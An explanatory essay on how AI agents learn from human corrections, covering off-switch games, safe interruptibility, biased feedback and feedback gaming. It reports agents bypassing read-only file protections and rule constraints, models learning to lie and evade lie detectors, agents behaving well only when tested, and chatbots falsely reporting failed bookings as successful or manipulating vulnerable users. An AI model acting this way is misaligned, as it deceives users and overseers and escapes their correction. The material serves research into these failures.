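The learner sees $\pi$ and wants *R*. The trouble is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose the office manager checks invoices carefully in the morning and approves everything after five o'clock. At least four explanations fit every one of these decisions:

| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses | What a helpful agent would do after five |
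|---|---|---|
| To prevent fraud | Well in the morning, badly when tired | Check invoices carefully |
| Careful checks in the morning and none after five | Perfectly | Approve everything |
| To let fraud through | By doing the opposite of what would achieve it | Help the fraudsters |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything at all |

Watching for longer does not help, because all four explanations always predict the same decisions. The ambiguity remains even if the learner already knows what the manager would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. In the worst case, a learner that acts on the wrong explanation loses at least half of the most it could lose.

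Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but that rule doesn't favour the first explanation here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. "The manager wants exactly what the manager does" and "the manager acts from habit" each add almost nothing to that description, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.

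The explanation that the manager loves fraud is nearly as simple as the one that the manager is tired. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds a few characters and leaves every decision unchanged. The sensible explanation needs more detail than the others because it has to specify how quickly the manager tires and how much worse the decisions get. This need for more detail is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. The whole argument also assumes a programming language without odd built-in shortcuts.

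They see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others plausibly want. A learner needs some of these assumptions too. RLHF uses a simple one, that people tend to choose the better option and make more random errors when two options are close. That assumption fails on invoices that reviewers get right 40% of the time, since they are wrong more often than right.

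The theorem still applies when the learner asks the manager for reasons, because speech is also behaviour, and the learner can use it only by assuming that people usually mean what they say. Experiments on the overseer also depend on assumptions about people. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adapts techniques for tampering with rewards into a tool for diagnosing a user's bias. This yields evidence that passive observation doesn't, but the learner still needs a theory of how people respond to interpret it.

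A learner can infer what people want more accurately if it has a better model of how they behave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. But even a correct model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who weigh the near future inconsistently, such as a manager who keeps planning to check the invoices tomorrow. Their behaviour doesn't provide enough information to determine which policy would serve them best.

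### Bias confined to some cases

Perhaps the learner could trust reviewers in general and query them harder where they go wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate what this would cost. A fraction $\alpha$ of cases are hard, and the right action on them differs between two possible worlds. In one world reviewers favour the better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and in the other with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. On all other cases their labels are coin flips. If $\gamma$ is the average value at stake, Gaikwad's bound says that a learner with *n* queries cannot guarantee a loss below

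$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

If 5% of cases are hard and reviewers are right on those either 60% or 40% of the time, the bound is $0.17\gamma$ after 100 queries and $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000. By this formula, the gap nearly disappears with enough data, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

The set-up supports a bleaker conclusion than the formula. Suppose invoices with new bank details are all genuine in one world and all fraudulent in another, and reviewers approve 60% of them in both. The learner receives identical labels in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart however many queries it makes. If it must choose between paying and refusing, and the stakes are the same in each world, it will lose at least half of $\gamma$ in one of them.

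Gaikwad proposes a signal that flags hard cases so the learner can concentrate its queries there. This would not help either, because the learner would only get more of the same labels. The firm would need information from outside the approvals, which it could get, for example, by calling the suppliers or checking later which payments it lost.

### Weighting reviewers by reliability

Developers have nonetheless tried to repair the labels they have. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives some annotators' labels more weight than others'. The method estimates the true preference in each comparison and how often each annotator gives each answer when a given preference is true, then uses each estimate to update the other until both stop changing. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable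 annotators agree. With the standard setting, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested this weighting on two collections of over 10,000 comparisons each, with two language models and three training methods. Scores on tests of general answer quality rose in 32 of 36 cases. The four losses were about a point or less, and most of the gains were roughly three points or less. The large gains all came with a training method called SimPO, which had performed badly on one of the collections without weighting. On that collection, weighting raised one model's win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the same model had scored 31.6% before any of this training.

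The method's higher rate of ties is more convincing evidence that it works. In one collection, it treated 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% when every annotator counted equally. Learning that its overseers have not settled a question would be useful to an agent.

The method assumes that a true preference exists and estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. Suppose four reviewers approve invoices with new bank details on sight, while a fifth phones the suppliers and rejects most of the invoices. The method will give the fifth a lower reliability score. Better tuning would not fix this, because the labels fit equally well if the learner swaps "better" and "worse" and treats every reliable annotator as reliably wrong. The learner can rule out that interpretation only by assuming that most people are mostly right, which is false when they share a bias.

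### Modelling the bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does use outside knowledge, namely what psychologists know about common errors. One example is a famous puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

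Their method adds a factor $\beta$ to the formula that links scores to choices:

$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more a choice reveals about the underlying scores, and when $\beta$ is near 0 the choice reveals almost nothing. Developers normally use one value for everybody. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, then lower $\beta$ for the choices that are more likely to be biased. At the start of training, three biased choices with a $\beta$ of 0.1 together have less influence on the learner than one sound choice with a $\beta$ of 1.

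They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, with training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed $\beta$ gave the right answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. A model trained with the adjusted $\beta$ was right 67.6% of the time. When the labels were evenly split, accuracy was 47.9% with a fixed $\beta$ and 82.7% with an adjusted one.

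This recovery from mostly wrong data is striking, but the conditions were favourable. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, and the questions had known answers. They also gave the judging model 20 checked examples of each bias, so that they could reverse its scores where they were consistently wrong. Those examples showed the direction of the error, which is the information missing in Gaikwad's problem. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

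Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a model decide which of people's preferences count. The risk is small in the Linda problem, because probability theory settles the answer. But an office manager who keeps choosing a familiar supplier over a cheaper one might be anchored on an old price, or might value a firm that delivered through a strike. A model that discounts the choice as bias could discard what the overseer actually intends.

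### Which output, but not why

A learner can still draw the wrong lesson from a sound preference, because a label records which output a person preferred but not why. The reason may even concern something that never happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, so a car that drives less well may learn to take it and go over the edge. In the paper's experiment, telling people different things about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Similarly, a manager who believes the purchasing agent verifies bank details will approve payments they would otherwise refuse.

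In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a language model whose better answers also tended to contain a particular irrelevant keyword. A second model compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons in the usual way. Further training then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

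When two answers differed in little besides the keyword, the rater preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on the rater's choices scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Human raters would have produced similar data. In a survey with the same instructions, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of comparisons, and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%.

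Hahm and colleagues then varied the link between keyword and quality. In these tests, they had the model write up to 16 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without retraining the model. The share of answers with the keyword still rose from 11% to 33% when the link was weak, but did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were equally good.

Replacing the reward model with an unbiased one did not stop the keyword from spreading, because the best answers still contained it. Three reward models designed to resist such errors did not solve the problem either. Two slowed the spread, but answer quality also improved much less. This makes sense because a learner that cannot distinguish the keyword from quality has to give up some quality to remove the keyword.

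Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the correlation into the model, and they call whether it would emerge naturally "an open question". But weaker links between quality and irrelevant features seem likely to arise by chance. If the purchasing agent happens to write its clearest requests for one stationer, a manager who rewards clear requests will also reward the agent for choosing that stationer.

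*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains a harmless, unplanned case of this problem, in which OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" one turned out to favour metaphors about such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers mentioning them above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

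That reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but as mentions of the creatures became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never launched with it, yet its answers mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor's had, because its training began before anyone found the cause and its training data included many texts containing the creature words. Nothing in the account links the faulty reward to human corrections, so it is evidence about how a learned habit spreads rather than how overseers err.

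### How far a correction should reach

A system can also apply a correction stored as an explicit rule to cases it wasn't meant for. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections into small programs and reusable database queries. Its developers simulated corrections to 299 questions and tested the results on 1,201 others. Accuracy improved greatly on most kinds of question. For identifying the platinum drug used in a trial, for instance, it rose from 56.0% to 88.8%. But on 17 questions about another class of cancer drugs, the system reused a rule learned for a related kind of question, and accuracy fell from 100% to 5.9%. An expert can at least withdraw a stored rule, unlike a behaviour spread through a model's parameters.

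More corrections can show how far a lesson applies, but the agent learns this slowly if they are noisy. Suppose the purchasing agent considers two readings of a denial, "not this supplier" and "never make large first payments", equally likely. If each later decision that could distinguish them has a 70% chance of being right, the decisions favoring one reading must outnumber those favoring the other by four before the agent can be 95% sure of it. If the manager wrote down the reason for the denial, the agent could do without most of this evidence.

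Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how much difference a written rule makes. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one, simulating both the user and the computer. The agent under test had to change a file but got a read-only error, which could mean that somebody had protected the file or that its permissions were set wrongly. The three agents tested mostly treated the error as a fault and got round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

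Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a line in the project's instructions forbidding agents to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

These sessions were simulations, and the agents read the rule at the start instead of learning it from corrections. Still, the drop to zero in two models suggests that they had mostly misread the error, and that one explicit sentence was enough to fix this. Ambiguity can't explain all of Kimi K3's 13 cases, because in one of them it described the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

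## Why penalising violations can reward avoiding correction

An agent can understand a rule perfectly well and still earn more reward by breaking it. Suppose that breaking a constraint earns an agent $v$ more than complying would, that an overseer catches each violation with probability $q$, and that every violation the overseer catches costs the agent $c$. On average, a violation then changes the agent's reward by

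$$v - qc$$

With $v = 10$ and $c = 20$, violations pay whenever $q$ is below 0.5.

Now suppose overseers catch 60% of violations, so the agent's average reward per violation is −2. If the agent starts complying, its average reward rises to 0. If it keeps breaking the constraint but overseers catch it only 30% of the time, its average reward rises to +4. Penalties become rarer in both cases, but training based only on reward will favour the agent that still breaks the constraint. *Correction avoidance* is learned behaviour that makes corrections rarer without removing what overseers meant to correct.

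Raising the penalty to $c = 100$ means that violations benefit the agent only if overseers catch fewer than 10% of them. But it also raises the agent's gain from each percentage point it takes off the catch rate, from 0.2 to 1. Inattentive overseers also make the necessary penalty very large. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, compliance is the better choice only if $c$ is more than seven times $v$, and at the 5% rate seen late in sessions, $c$ must be more than 20 times $v$.

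### Penalties for the purchasing agent

Suppose the firm penalises the purchasing agent whenever the office manager objects to a payment. The manager's chance of noticing a bad payment depends partly on the agent, which writes the requests that the manager reads. Training reinforces variations in the agent's behaviour that earn more reward, and some will earn more only because they make bad payments harder to notice, so the manager objects less often. The agent can therefore learn to avoid correction without planning to deceive anyone.

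Refusing a payment before the money leaves deters violations more than penalising them afterwards, even if the manager catches no more of them. When the manager refuses a payment, the agent incurs the penalty and also loses what it would have gained. The agent's average gain per violation is then $(1-q)v - qc$, so with $v = 10$ and $c = 20$ it gains from violations only if $q$ is below one third.

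Managers also object to harmless payments. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused about 14% of safe requests even with the most helpful display. If each refusal carried a penalty of 20, an agent that proposed only harmless payments would still lose 2.8 per request on average, and could increase its reward by asking less often.

Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design note for Agent Lightning, describes a current example of such a penalty. Agent Lightning is software for training agents by reinforcement learning, and Microsoft worries that training without built-in controls could produce agents that "learn to circumvent governance controls". Its software therefore subtracts from the reward for each policy violation, and more for serious ones, and ends the training episode immediately after a critical violation. It also records every violation so that people can later examine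 what the agent learned.

Microsoft expects this to teach agents that violations are penalised. That seems right for rules a program can check, such as the 500-euro limit, because the program will catch nearly every breach. Agents seem less likely to learn the same about payments that defeat the limit's purpose. A fraudulent payment of 400 euros obeys the rule, so it brings no penalty and leaves no entry in the record.

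Ending the episode also penalises violations unevenly. Unless the developer adds a further deduction, the agent loses only the reward it would have received in the rest of the task, which may be very little near the end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with an off switch. If a shutdown leaves the agent with zero further reward, the agent benefits from preventing it when it expects its future reward to be positive, and from causing it when it expects that reward to be negative.

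In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested similar arithmetic with language models. A lie detector influenced the labels in their training data. An undetected lie earned a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1, so lying had a higher expected reward than telling the truth if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. They first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces the better ones. In some runs, the trained model lied in over 85% of its answers and evaded the detector.

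However, GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and gives the model less opportunity to explore, the rate of lying stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. The rewards were the same for both methods, so knowing which behaviour gets the most reward isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn.

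### Learning from interruptions

Microsoft notes that its penalties work with any algorithm that uses a single number as its reward, but algorithms differ in how they respond when an overseer steps in and changes an action. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot can learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

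Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, handle this differently. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move this estimate towards a target. For Q-learning the target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and for Sarsa it is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new situation, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, even if a person forced it. If we ignore $\gamma$, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because the best action there is carrying a box. Sarsa gives it 0.5, because half the time the next action is a shutdown. So only Sarsa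 ranks sorting boxes above going outside.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property in the limit. Sarsa needs a small change to have it. When a person interrupts, the update must use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. They also show that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible, so high intelligence alone does not force an agent to resist being switched off.

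The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by making the stop button unreliable at first and gradually raising its chance of working towards certainty. Few firms would accept an unreliable stop button on an agent that makes payments.

They also leave open whether the result extends to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as GRPO and many other methods for training language models do. Leike and colleagues list these algorithms as not safely interruptible, but add that a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

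### Which algorithms ignore a supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other kinds of intervention. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In each state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

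The modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the standard one: $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. If payment software blocks large orders, $P_A$ is zero for those orders, whatever the agent chooses. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers supervisors who test how an agent behaves in one setting before letting it act in another.

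Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with such a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which earns −3. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose, to guarantee exploration.

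Each of four algorithms reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the payoffs, and the last row adds an honest agent for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | Action in simulation | Attempted action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | −2.6 |
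| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest agent | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning ignores the supervisor because it records the bad result under "abort", the action that took place, and doesn't change its estimate for "exploit". Virtual Sarsa also ignores the supervisor because it updates from the agent's own next choice, as in Orseau and Armstrong's fix. Empirical Sarsa updates from what actually happens next, so it learns to avoid the state where the supervisor intervenes, but it doesn't take the supervisor into account when choosing an action within that state.

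Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most total reward, so a policy benefits from any effect on the supervisor that raises its reward. In this environment, they produce an agent that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards, and it earns more than the honest agent.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Both also keep trying to exploit the flaw however often the supervisor corrects them, and learn nothing from the corrections. That suits an emergency stop, which should work every time and need not teach the agent anything. It would defeat the purpose of the manager's denials, which the firm wants the agent to learn from.

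An algorithm that ignores its supervisors can also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made its later actions erratic. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it. Developers can get an algorithm to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it. The algorithm then treats the effects of drinking as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

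Penalising the agent for each denial has the same effect on corrections. Once the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, avoiding it becomes part of the task, and even Q-learning will learn to do so. Results about interruptions that only replace the agent's action therefore do not apply when the developer also penalises the agent for being interrupted.

### Treating a refusal as information

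An agent may have reason to accept a refusal if it treats the refusal as evidence about what people want rather than as a penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a human and a robot in which both do better when the human's preferences are satisfied. The robot has an action in mind but does not know how much it is worth to the human. It can propose the action and let the human decide, switch itself off, or act without asking, which in effect disables its off switch.

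Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. A human who knows its value but errs at rate $r$ approves a good action with probability $1-r$ and a bad one with probability $r$.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
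| Defer to a human who errs at rate $r$ | $1-r$ | $-r$ | $0.6-r$ |

Deferring beats acting alone only if $0.6 - r$ exceeds 0.2, so $r$ must be below 0.4. If the time lost by asking reduced the value of deferring by 0.1, $r$ would have to be below 0.3. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, deferring is better only while $r$ is below $1-p$, the robot's own estimate of how often it would be wrong acting alone. A robot that is 95% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

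Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They then let the human make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and describe the robot's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot's gain from deferring is

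$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H]$ measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worth most when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions closely reflect the action's value. If a tired manager approves everything, both terms are zero for an action the robot expects to be good. Deferring is then worth no more than acting alone, and any drawback to asking makes it worse.

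Refusals of safe requests also matter. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, users blocked 136 dangerous ones and 2,864 safe ones. An agent acting for the user's benefit should defer only if allowing a dangerous request would do more than 21 times as much harm as allowing a safe one would do good. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm, but many smaller mistakes would not.

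Developers could make the robot less certain so that it defers more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. More deference is also not always desirable. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers a broader range of human errors and reaches a similar conclusion, that the robot has to be uncertain enough to accept a shutdown but certain enough to get anything done.

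The original game lasts one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might gain by disabling its off switch, consulting that source and then deciding. The human in the game also knows everything relevant, unlike an office manager reading a one-line request.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what can happen when each side knows something the other doesn't. A person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both of them these payoffs:

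| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant and the person want the same thing, and the person makes no mistakes, yet they do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

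This would not happen if the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, because the person could then make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less often. Better approval screens therefore do not guarantee that an agent will ask more often.

### When the agent's model is wrong

All these results assume the agent has the right idea of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when it doesn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's version, a programming error gives the agent a reward function with a wrong sign 10% of the time. For half the possible human preferences, one action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty agent values it at +54.

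This combination occurs 5% of the time and lowers the game's average by 2.5. Nobody can make up the loss, because the human can gain at most 2. Letting the human order a shutdown does not help. The faulty agent treats the order as evidence about the human's preferences, but it carries on because it rates the action as good under every preference it considers possible.

Reviewers' mistakes, like a programmer's, can give a reward the wrong sign. A reward model trained on the choices of reviewers who usually misjudge invoices with new bank details has the wrong sign for those invoices. An agent that relied on this model would be mistaken about exactly the payments on which the manager most needed to overrule the agent.

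Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had already proposed some protection against wrong models. They found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. Developers can therefore err on the side of obedience by giving the robot a richer model. The robot can also check its own model. Under one standard way of estimating preferences, a robot with a sound model should obey nearly all first orders, so if it is inclined to disobey them, its model is probably missing something.

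Carey considers a related proposal of theirs, in which the agent obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. This check fails if the agent can't tell two actions apart. A purchasing agent that stored "pay" and "pay after checking the bank details" as the same action would predict the manager's orders perfectly, then pay every invoice without checking.

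Carey prefers a small, separate module that carries out shutdown orders regardless of the rest of the system's reasoning, with code simple enough to verify. In Carey's example, the module turns the human's loss into an average gain of 0.9. But this works only if the agent has no way to avoid the module and nothing to gain from avoiding it. Carey thinks it is "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the same framework, and so objects only to relying on the agent's uncertainty alone.

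In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) proved that an agent that gains by acting without asking cannot harm the human by doing so if two conditions hold. A shared measure must track how each side's own choices affect its payoff, and the human must not otherwise benefit from being asked.

### Learners that influence what they are taught

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it also has an incentive to steer its learning towards goals that are easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child would receive a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor, and the first parent asked decides which career counts. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can earn more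 by asking the mother, but this is choosing the goal instead of learning it.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it learns on average. A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available for becoming a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better judged by either career alone.

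An agent may also gain by not asking. In one experiment, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the rewards for banker and doctor. It went straight for the banker's money and received 4.9 by this mixed reward, whereas asking would have left it with less than 1. Under the doctor reward, which either parent would have confirmed, it earned −0.1. A purchasing agent in the same position would earn more reward by leaving a question open than by asking a manager whose answer it could predict.

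Preventing the agent from shifting the average is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. The program then gains by losing, which is much easier, but the average has not changed because each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose victory is rewarded.

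They therefore define a stricter standard. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them reveals the answer. Any process can meet this standard if the agent learns what people would have told it had it followed some fixed default behaviour. The purchasing agent might learn how the manager would have answered a standard request that included all the relevant facts. Nothing the agent did to the real request would change that answer.

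The remedy requires developers to define the default behaviour in advance and the agent to work out what would have happened under it. Developers must therefore still do some of the advance specification that corrections were meant to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

How strongly this affects a real agent depends on what its training rewards. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so the language model gets no extra reward for influencing how people will judge the next batch. The incentive appears when an agent is rewarded over a long task in which people correct it several times and each correction changes what counts as success. Training on people's approval of single steps, a safeguard discussed below, limits this incentive by not rewarding a step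 for its later effects.

People's preferences can also change, and an agent may influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing alignment methods may reward an agent for influencing preferences in questionable ways. After months with an agent that always made vetting suppliers seem a nuisance, a manager might care less about vetting and sincerely approve payments they would once have refused. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned agent should do in such cases. Each one either may allow undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be practical.

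## Experiments and incidents in which systems gamed human feedback

An agent with an incentive to avoid correction may never learn to do so. To learn it, the agent has to try the behaviour by chance during training, and the people giving feedback have to let it succeed. *Feedback gaming* means raising the score people give without doing better at what they want. Avoiding correction is a form of feedback gaming when corrections lower the score. Researchers have produced feedback gaming in experiments, and three companies have described versions of it in their own products.

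### Simulated users and false bookings

The starkest results come from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The ratings came from language models playing users, which the researchers had set up to reward bad behaviour in four settings.

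| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a decision | Getting the user to try something harmful, which the user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
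| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The booking setting is closest to the work of an agent. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users usually gave the chatbot a bad rating when it reported the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that it had made the booking. At other times it asked whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept requesting details as though nothing had gone wrong. A purchasing agent whose manager sees only the agent's reports would be in much the same position after a failed payment, at least until the supplier complained to the manager.

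These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of them outside the advice setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed them.

Few real populations consist entirely of people who reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, some described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Reading transcripts could also have missed the problem, because a developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with an exploitable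 user.

Williams and colleagues say that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue only that a small minority of real users would plausibly give such ratings, and that this is enough for the problem to arise.

### Two repairs that sometimes backfired

The researchers also tried to fix the problem, in one case by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. It did better on the public tests, however, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

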